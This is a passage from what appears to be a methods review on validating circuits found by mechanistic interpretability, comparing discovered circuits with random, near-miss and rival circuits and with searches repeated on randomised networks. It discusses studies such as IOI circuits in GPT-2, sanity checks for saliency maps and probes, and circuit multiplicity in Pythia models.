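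The best evidence for this view comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits several times and penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each gives the right name on every prompt with all other edges zeroed. Chen and colleagues conclude that any discovered circuit is "one valid realisation among many". (They describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits have roughly twice as much in common as chance predicts.)

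This evidence shows that alternative circuits exist, but a discovered circuit would tie with random ones only if good alternatives were common. Chen and colleagues found theirs by optimisation. There are more than 10^2,200 ways to choose 1,200 edges from the roughly 32,500 in their graph, so even a trillion good circuits would be far too rare for random draws to find. In tests on IOI by Shi and colleagues, the discovered circuit outperformed random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

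Whether redundancy produces a tie depends partly on how many heads are needed to do the task. Suppose that GPT-2 small's 144 heads formed 28 separate groups of five, with four heads left over, and that each group could do the task alone. Only about 0.4% of random sets of 26 heads would contain a complete group, so a discovered circuit would still beat nearly all of them. (Groups that share heads could be more numerous, which would raise this figure.) Now suppose instead that any one of four heads could do the task alone. About 55% of random sets would contain at least one of the four, so a discovered circuit of 26 heads would tie with them. But the behaviour would then need only one head, so the claim that it needs 26 would be false.

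*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested redundancy and random controls in the same experiment, using questions that need an intermediate step. One question requires getting from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the correct one ("Scar"). Replacing the values of 12 random neurons in the same layers never had this effect.

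Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. The selected neurons were therefore redundant, but they were still clearly better than random ones. The main limits are that Yavuz drew only one random set per question and took all the alternative subsets from neurons the search had already picked.

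The comparisons by Das inside and outside the discovered hundred show a similar pattern on a larger scale.

Redundancy can explain a tie with random circuits, but researchers need separate evidence for it. They can remove the discovered circuit and search again, as in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, where the second search found almost nothing. They can also test whether removing two parts at once does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. It should if each part is a backup for the other, as Gong and colleagues found for the Name Mover Heads and their backups.

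For every pair of heads in its circuit, the jet study compared the damage from removing both together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For the pairs it calls most redundant, the joint damage was less than the sum. Removing the two first-layer heads together did much less damage than the sum, and roughly as much as removing one of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the heads compensate for each other. But if they did, removing one should have done little harm, and it did a great deal. The result fits better if the task requires both heads at once, or if removing one had already brought the score close to its minimum.

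The claim that a tied circuit is still correctly described needs its own test. The jet researchers argue that their circuit is valuable partly because it has a clear structure, in which some heads supply a signal, others relay it and one reads it out, and that random sets generally lack such a structure. They could test this by running the same analysis on the eight random sets that matched the circuit's score. If those sets had an equally neat structure, it would be no reason to prefer the discovered circuit. Otherwise, the result would support the researchers' description in a way that the keep-only score cannot.

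## Repeating the search on a randomised network

A discovered circuit is selected by a search over many candidates, while each random circuit is drawn once, without optimisation. Part of the discovered circuit's advantage may therefore come from the search, which would have returned a best-scoring circuit even if the network had no mechanism for the behaviour.

The six-head circuit in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* beat 96% of random sets of six. The best of M random sets beats, on average, M/(M + 1) of all random sets, so a researcher could expect to reach 96% by testing 24 random sets and keeping the best. The study's own search involved 80 single-head removals.

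### What held-out data leaves in place

Testing on new data removes only part of this advantage. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 meaningless subsets on one batch of prompts, keeps the best, and compares it with fresh random subsets on a new batch. How well the chosen subset does depends on how strongly the subsets' scores correlate across the two batches. The table assumes normally distributed scores.

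| Correlation between batches | Fresh subsets beaten on the search batch | Fresh subsets beaten on a new batch | Chance of beating at least 95% on a new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 89% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

If the scores are pure noise, the winning subset loses its whole advantage on new data. But if the subsets differ in ways that last from one batch to the next, the winner keeps most of its lead. These differences need not involve the behaviour under study. For example, removing first-layer heads does more damage than removing other heads on almost any task.

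Huang's copying experiment in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* resembles the last row. Huang scored each set by the average effect of its heads, so the chosen set had the highest score of all 481 million possible sets of five on the prompts used for the search. The heads' ranking barely changed on the held-out prompts, so the chosen set was almost certain to beat nearly all the random sets there too. This result confirms that these heads consistently matter more than others, but a network that had never learned to copy might also contain five such heads.

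Separating the selection and test prompts more strictly removes more of the luck. Dahiya and Blondin used different names and sentence templates for choosing heads and for measuring their effect, and took the replacement values from a third group of prompts. But researchers usually still don't run a search to choose the controls. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by attention, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and kept eight. On 256 new prompts, ablating these eight did much more damage than ablating matched controls. The eight were chosen for their causal effects but the controls only for their attention and output size, so some of the difference still comes from the search.

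The remedy is to search for the baseline as well. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) does this for one step of its method. The researchers used routing information to divide 2,000 examples into four groups, fitted a statistical model of head activity to each, and kept the highest of the four agreement scores, which was 0.191. Since the highest of four scores tends to be high even for arbitrary groups, they repeated the fitting and the selection on ten random divisions. These averaged 0.085, and none exceeded 0.151. (With ten draws, the rank p-value is 0.09, not the 0.00 that the paper gives.)

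*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) measures the advantage directly in models of brain circuits. The researchers labelled a scrambled wiring diagram "real" and compared it with other scrambled diagrams in their usual way. It outperformed them under every type of scrambling they tried. This spurious advantage was about 0.02 when the selection rule kept 45% of the model's possible settings and 0.18 when it kept 10%.

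### Earlier versions of the control

A more thorough control is to repeat the entire discovery method on a network with randomised weights or on a task with shuffled labels, where there should be nothing to find. This idea predates most work on circuits.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Maps from two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained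 network.

The verdict partly depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the maps stayed similar by a measure that ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When the measure included this sign, the similarity fell to about zero. The verdict also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks.

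*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a similar check for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. A probe may succeed by learning the task itself, even if the network does not represent the property clearly. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

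*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this measure to test probes trained to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained the control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

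A control task can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single fixed label in a control task, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorise words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, although it was the most selective by the paper's other tests.

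The LessWrong pruning experiment with nonsense targets applied the same idea to circuits. Pruning found a circuit for those targets too, and only its larger size distinguished it from the circuit for the real task.

### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of control into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

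The paper reports a similar result with BERT, an early language model. The researchers randomised all of BERT's weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many of the correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the significant correlations, but it would not explain the probe's success.

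The formal test has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the discovery method on the trained network and record the score, T.
3. Randomise the network B times, each time running the whole method again and recording the new score.
4. Calculate the rank p-value from the number of randomised networks that score at least T.

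Unlike an ordinary random circuit, each draw in this test includes a search.

The researchers applied the test to three sets of probes, with 100 randomised networks for each. On film-review sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. The other layers could still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

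For the third set, the researchers predicted the locations of places from the activity of Pythia-160M. This time they randomised the layers but kept the learned word representations, which explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. By the last layer of the randomised models, this fell to about 38%. The trained model did slightly better than the randomised ones, and the difference was clearly significant by its final layers.

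Keeping the word representations is one example of a milder randomisation. The paper lists several others, and each suits a different claim:

- Reinitialising a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find an equally good explanation for an arbitrary task.
- Using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the result depends on later training.
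- Rotating the activity at one layer at random tests claims about individual neurons. It cannot test a standard linear probe, which scores the same after a rotation.

The choice matters even more for circuits, which the paper's experiments do not cover. An untrained network cannot do a task such as indirect object identification, so its average logit difference is close to zero with or without ablation. The usual faithfulness formula then divides by a number close to zero. Researchers can avoid this by scoring circuits on the task itself, or by randomising only enough of the network to leave some of the behaviour intact.

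### Subnetworks in untrained networks

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran an early version of this control on subnetworks. They trained image and language models to pick the odd one out of four examples. In one task, three images showed a shape that was inside another shape and touching it, while the fourth broke one of these conditions. They wanted to know whether the model checked "inside" and "touching" in separate parts of the network.

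For each condition, they trained a mask that switched individual weights on or off until the remaining subnetwork could check that condition. When only the subnetwork is kept, it should do better on examples that depend on its own condition than on those that depend on the other one. When it is removed, the rest of the network should show the reverse pattern. The trained models generally behaved this way.

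Lepori and colleagues then trained masks in the same way on networks with random weights. These untrained networks also contained subnetworks that could check one condition and not the other. An image network has 19 to 28 million weights to choose from, and choosing which ones to keep is itself a form of training. However, removing the subnetwork from the untrained image networks reduced accuracy to chance on both conditions. In the untrained language networks, removal often left accuracy higher on the targeted condition than on the other, the opposite of what would happen if the subnetwork were a separate mechanism for that condition.

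The table shows how often each test found a significant difference between trained and untrained networks at the 5% level.

| Model | Conditions tested | Keep-only test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT-Small (language) | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The keep-only results for images would therefore have been almost worthless as evidence of what the trained networks had learned. A comparison with random subnetworks of the same size would probably not have revealed this, because those subnetworks would have failed in both the trained and the randomised networks.

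However, the control repeated only part of the search. For each trained model and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings and kept the one that gave the clearest removal pattern on validation data. They reused these settings for the untrained networks. Some of the difference on the removal test may therefore come from tuning that only the trained networks received.

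### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also leave the language model intact and randomise part of the tool they use to interpret it. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, which has an encoder that determines when each feature is active and a decoder that gives each feature a direction in the model's activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. One had a frozen random encoder, another had a frozen random decoder, and the third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

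The restricted versions came close to the fully trained ones on several standard tests. In the paper's main comparisons, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without changing others.

The closest matches generally came from the soft-frozen decoder, the mildest of the three restrictions. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so this version can learn a good deal. Freezing a part completely often lowered the scores much more. For one type of autoencoder, the share of variation it reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.79 with the soft-frozen decoder, but to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and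 0.60 with a frozen encoder. On fact editing, another type scored 0.72 to 0.74 when fully trained, 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder and 0.63 with a frozen encoder.

Predicting a concept from a single feature was the exception. At one setting, a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and a frozen encoder scored 0.65, while guessing scores 0.50. These scores also benefit from search, because the test picks the best feature for each concept from at least 73,728, and some features in a collection that large will match a concept by chance.

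Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The researchers conclude that the standard tests cannot certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they do not claim that autoencoders never find them.

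Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and found that autoencoders trained on its activity still produced features that seemed interpretable. Randomising the language model tests whether a good score depends on anything that model learned, while freezing the encoder or decoder tests whether it depends on what the autoencoder learned.

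### The two controls compared

| | Random circuits | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| What changes at random | The components in the circuit | The network's weights or the task's labels |
| What stays the same | The trained network, the task, the circuit's size and the test | The architecture, the discovery method and the test |
| Question | Does this circuit do better than an arbitrary part of the same network? | Does the method find a better circuit here than where there is nothing to find? |
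| Cost of each draw | One run of the test | A full search and one run of the test |
| False positives it can miss | Circuits that win because of the search | Circuits that score well because almost any part of the trained network would |

Suppose a faulty discovery method ignores the task and always returns an arbitrary 95% of a network's components. If a trained network tolerates losing the other 5%, the circuit will preserve much of its behaviour, whereas an untrained network has no behaviour to preserve. Repeating the search on an untrained network would therefore make the method look successful. A comparison with random circuits of the same size would reveal the fault, because they would score just as well.

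Suppose a method is flexible enough to build a working circuit for any task from any large set of weights. Its circuits will easily beat random ones, so the ordinary baseline will not reveal this flexibility. Repeating the search on an untrained network will reveal it, because the method will succeed there too.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both kinds of control when steering a model along a direction that is supposed to represent a particular cue. It compares this direction with random ones that have the same statistical spread as the model's activity, to test whether any typical direction would affect the output. It also fits a new direction to shuffled labels by the same procedure, to test whether the procedure could produce the effect without any information about the cue.

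The main obstacle to repeating a search is the computing time it takes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and that several of the milder randomisations need no more than one extra pass through the network. Repeating a probe 20 times takes little compute, but repeating a method that has to train a mask takes much more. Each experiment by Lepori and colleagues took about one hour on a single graphics processor, so 20 repetitions would take about 20 hours for each condition. Repeating the tuning as well, with 24 combinations of settings each time, would bring the total to about 480 hours.

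## What beating random circuits leaves unsettled

A circuit that beats random circuits can still be only one of many that would pass the same tests, even if the search that found it finds nothing comparable in a randomised network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 discovered circuits beat all 100 of their random edge sets, but in the largest model, circuits for the same task shared only slightly more than half of their edges.

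### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In the copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands, plus a fifth condition that draws from all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency. They generated three sets of prompts per condition and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

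The researchers compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits from different bands averaged 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.37 share about 54% of their edges. Random edge sets as small as the largest model's circuits would have an index of only about 0.01, so the circuits have a substantial part in common.

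Someone who found one circuit on rare words and another on common words might wrongly conclude that the model copies the two kinds of word by different mechanisms. Comparing each circuit with its random sets would not reveal the mistake, because both circuits beat all of theirs.

The researchers tested the idea directly by adding the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core of edges that appeared in all five. In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. This control is more informative than the 100 scattered edge sets because the random edges join a circuit that already partly works.

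The condition-specific edges were unstable and never produced a correct answer on their own. About nine in ten appeared in only one of the three extractions from the same condition. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest.

Such tests might be unable to detect different mechanisms, so the researchers trained small transformers to use two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

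*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the 75 circuits do not reflect a different mechanism for each frequency band. When several edges could serve the same function, small differences between prompts can determine which ones ACDC keeps. The paper distinguishes this from the stronger claim that a model contains several independent pathways, which its results are consistent with but do not establish.

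The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, grammatical agreement, the difference reversed in four of the five models. The method also keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so it could miss cases where two frequency bands use the same edge at different positions.

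### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed all the good circuits in a very small network, which nobody can do for a language model. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

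The network's 18 connections allow 262,144 subsets, so the 85 perfect circuits are rare, and most of them would probably do well against random circuits of their size. But the comparison could not help a researcher choose among them, since they all have the same perfect score.

Choosing a circuit also didn't settle how it worked. For each perfect circuit, Méloux and colleagues found, on average, 536 ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings onto it.

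When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also finds more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers, and only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

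XOR has only four inputs, so it places few constraints on a circuit. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out many more candidates, and training the small network to compute several gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

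How much this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses needs a reason to reject the alternatives.

### New prompts and new settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, three of the same researchers measured how much the circuits discovered in language models vary. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit on each. They also repeated the search on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over three models and up to three tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

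| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

(The paraphrase row leaves out one task, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.)

Some of this variation comes from the model. When the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly, on IOI in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A different sample of prompts can therefore easily change which edges the circuit includes.

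Changes to the method had larger effects. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, one change of settings reduced the Jaccard index to 0.086 on Greater-Than, and another reduced it to 0.071 on IOI. However, these circuits are tiny. On Greater-Than, the two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, and their index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. On IOI, the circuits had nine and six edges and shared one.

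The IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. The differences among these circuits therefore show that the search is unstable, but not that the model contains several good circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is better evidence that a model can contain several, because most of its circuits differ from one another and still work.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error across bootstrap samples. They could also rank each bootstrapped circuit against random circuits of its own size. If only some of the bootstrapped circuits beat the random ones, the original circuit's success against the baseline may have depended on the choice of prompts.

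### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A comparison with random circuits also relies on the score to put circuits in the right order. Geng and colleagues tested this for pairs of circuits of the same size. They say that a score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

F is the circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts. Q measures behaviour on a separate set, under resample ablation. For most tasks, Q is the share of answers that match the full model's, but for Greater-Than it is the share of predicted years that are late enough.

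Their experiments with edited versions of known circuits showed that misranking can occur without any search. To see whether it also affects real discoveries, they ran four methods 30 times on each task and adjusted every output to the size of the known circuit. On the four tasks with ordinary pretrained models, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked the following shares of pairs from the same method:

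- 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep
- 15.9% for EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG
- 20.6% for ACDC
- 24.4% for EAP-IG

Most of these errors were small. Choosing the circuit with the better score lowered Q by between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points on average. Q comes from 100 prompts, each tested with three replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point gap is three answers out of 300. Some of the reversals may be sampling noise.

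Some errors among the edited circuits were larger. For the four pretrained-model tasks, 333 of 2,879 misrankings under resample ablation involved a loss of at least five points, as did 10,607 of 16,234 under zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues then tested their explanation, context distortion, on 100 misranked pairs from the discovery outputs. They chose pairs with a gap in Q of at least half a point and the same wrong order on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the full model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether this corrected the order. They tried up to 50 selections of connections and counted a success only if a selection also worked on the held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs, and for 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

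This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. But with 50 attempts per pair, some selections could have reversed the order for reasons unrelated to the original error. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses their order.

### What misranking does to a random baseline

Misranking can make a circuit's rank p-value too high or too low. If a discovered circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than all 100 random circuits, its p-value should be 1/101, or about 0.01. But if the score wrongly ranks five random circuits above it, the p-value becomes 6/101, or about 0.06.

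Geng and colleagues did not test uniformly random circuits, so their misranking rates cannot be applied directly here, but some of their edited circuits are fairly close to random. For Greater-Than, they made 30 circuits by replacing half of the known circuit's edges with outside edges, and another 30 by replacing three quarters. These circuits averaged 56% and 54% on Q, compared with 99.7% for the known circuit. Under zero ablation, faithfulness misranked the known circuit against 46 of the 60. A researcher who used these 60 circuits as the baseline would have concluded that the known circuit was worse than most alternatives.

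The danger is probably smaller when the random circuits are scattered edges that carry almost no signal, because the discovered circuit then usually outperforms them by a very wide margin. It is greater when the random circuits are harder to beat, such as connected sets of paths or heads from the same layers.

Changing the scoring formula is not enough to remove the problem. Among the discovery outputs for the four pretrained-model tasks, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the same worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. Repeating the ranking with another kind of ablation and checking the circuits' answers on new prompts makes more sense. If the discovered circuit's rank changes greatly between ablations, the result depends on how the researcher replaced the missing signals.

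### Near-miss circuits

To make a near-miss circuit, a researcher swaps a few of the discovered circuit's components for others from outside it. Most of the working structure remains, so the near-miss circuit avoids the broken paths of random edge sets, and the comparison tests whether the particular components matter.

Geng and colleagues' edited circuits show what such a comparison can reveal. The table gives Q as a percentage, averaged over 30 circuits for each number of swaps. In the acronym task, the model predicts the letters of an acronym.

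| Task | Circuit size | Original | One swap | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 53.0 |
| Greater-Than | 235 edges | 99.7 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.0 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 13.4 |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 69.5 | 48.8 |

(For the acronym circuit, 10% rounds to one head.)

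Swapping one edge in the IOI circuit makes almost no difference on average, while swapping 96 edges lowers the score by 12 points. The results support the circuit as a whole much better than the inclusion of any one edge. Beating random circuits would not show this, because the original and nearly all of its one-edge variants would beat them by about the same margin.

When swapping out an edge makes no difference, the edge may be unnecessary or the test may be too insensitive to detect its effect. *What Would Falsify It?* addresses a similar ambiguity in comparisons with random sets. It accepts a comparison only if, on a separate subset of the data, the effect of the selected components is large enough relative to both its own spread and the effect of matched random components. Near-miss comparisons need a similar check.

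When a swap lowers the score, the cause may be the loss of the original component or the addition of its replacement. Researchers can separate the two effects by removing a component without adding another, and by adding one without removing any.

Comparing a discovered circuit with near-miss circuits also doesn't give an ordinary rank p-value, because every near-miss circuit is a modification of the discovered one. Reporting how many near-miss circuits match the original at each number of swaps is clearer.

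### Rival circuits of the same size

Near misses all resemble the discovered circuit, so testing them cannot reveal a very different circuit that works equally well. Another discovery method might find one. The circuit it finds is also a fairer comparison than a random circuit, because it too comes from a search. Geng and colleagues make this comparison for the same four tasks. The table gives average Q in per cent, with every circuit the same size as the published one.

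| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

The published IOI circuit does better than the average output of every method. The docstring circuit does worse than three of the four averages, and it gives the model's answer only about a third of the time. But in Shi and colleagues' tests, the docstring circuit outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges. Those tests used a different score, but the contrast shows that a circuit can beat random circuits of that size and still reproduce the model poorly.

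Comparing a circuit with one found by another method is a stricter test than comparing it with a random circuit only if the other method works at the chosen size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG needed between 1.5 and 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover at least half of the model's accuracy. Beating an EAP-IG circuit at ACDC's size therefore adds little to beating random edges. Comparing methods over a range of sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do in their benchmark, shows the sizes at which each method works well enough to be a useful comparison.

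The circuit that best reproduces a model's behaviour may still not be the mechanism the model uses. Geng and colleagues also tested ten models from *INTERPBENCH*, whose circuits researchers chose in advance. On all ten, the circuits EAP-IG found matched the model's answers, on average, at least as often as the known circuit did. On one of them, the known circuit matched 97.8% of the answers and the EAP-IG circuits averaged 100%.

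### Different wording and different tasks

Random, near-miss and rival circuits usually all face prompts for the same task. A circuit could beat them because it responds to a particular word or sentence pattern in those prompts. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) proposes four checks on whether a mechanism is specific to the claimed behaviour:

- **Nuisance rewrites** change the wording but not the behaviour, so the circuit should still have its effect. This tests whether the result depends on a particular template.
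- **Matched negatives** look similar but do not call for the behaviour, so the effect should disappear. This tests whether the circuit responds to superficial features of the prompt.
- **Off-target tests** measure damage to other behaviours, to detect components that matter for almost everything.
- **Cheap baselines with the same budget** test whether a simple selection rule would have worked as well.

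For the IOI example, a nuisance rewrite could replace "gave an apple to" with "handed a letter to". A matched negative could change the second "John" to "Paul", so that no name repeats. If the circuit still favoured "Mary" over "John" just as strongly, it would probably not be detecting the repetition. Random circuits are a natural baseline that takes little compute, and researchers can run the other three checks on them too.

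*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* includes a candidate circuit that differed greatly from random ones, but in the wrong direction. Its heads had similar activity on one group of texts, so removing them should have raised the model's loss on those texts. Instead, the loss was 5.64 standard deviations lower than when random heads were removed. The difference was even larger on the other texts, at 12.94 standard deviations, so the effect was not specific to the first group. Researchers therefore need to state in advance which direction counts as a success and on which inputs.

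The strength of an intervention can also affect how specific it looks. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* plots the effect on the target behaviour against off-target damage over a range of strengths, and calls the curve a specificity frontier. If a discovered circuit has a larger target effect than random circuits at every level of off-target damage, its advantage doesn't depend on a convenient choice of strength. The paper's evidence is a controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2, in which measuring only the target effect missed failures involving wording and negation. This evidence shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are among published circuits.
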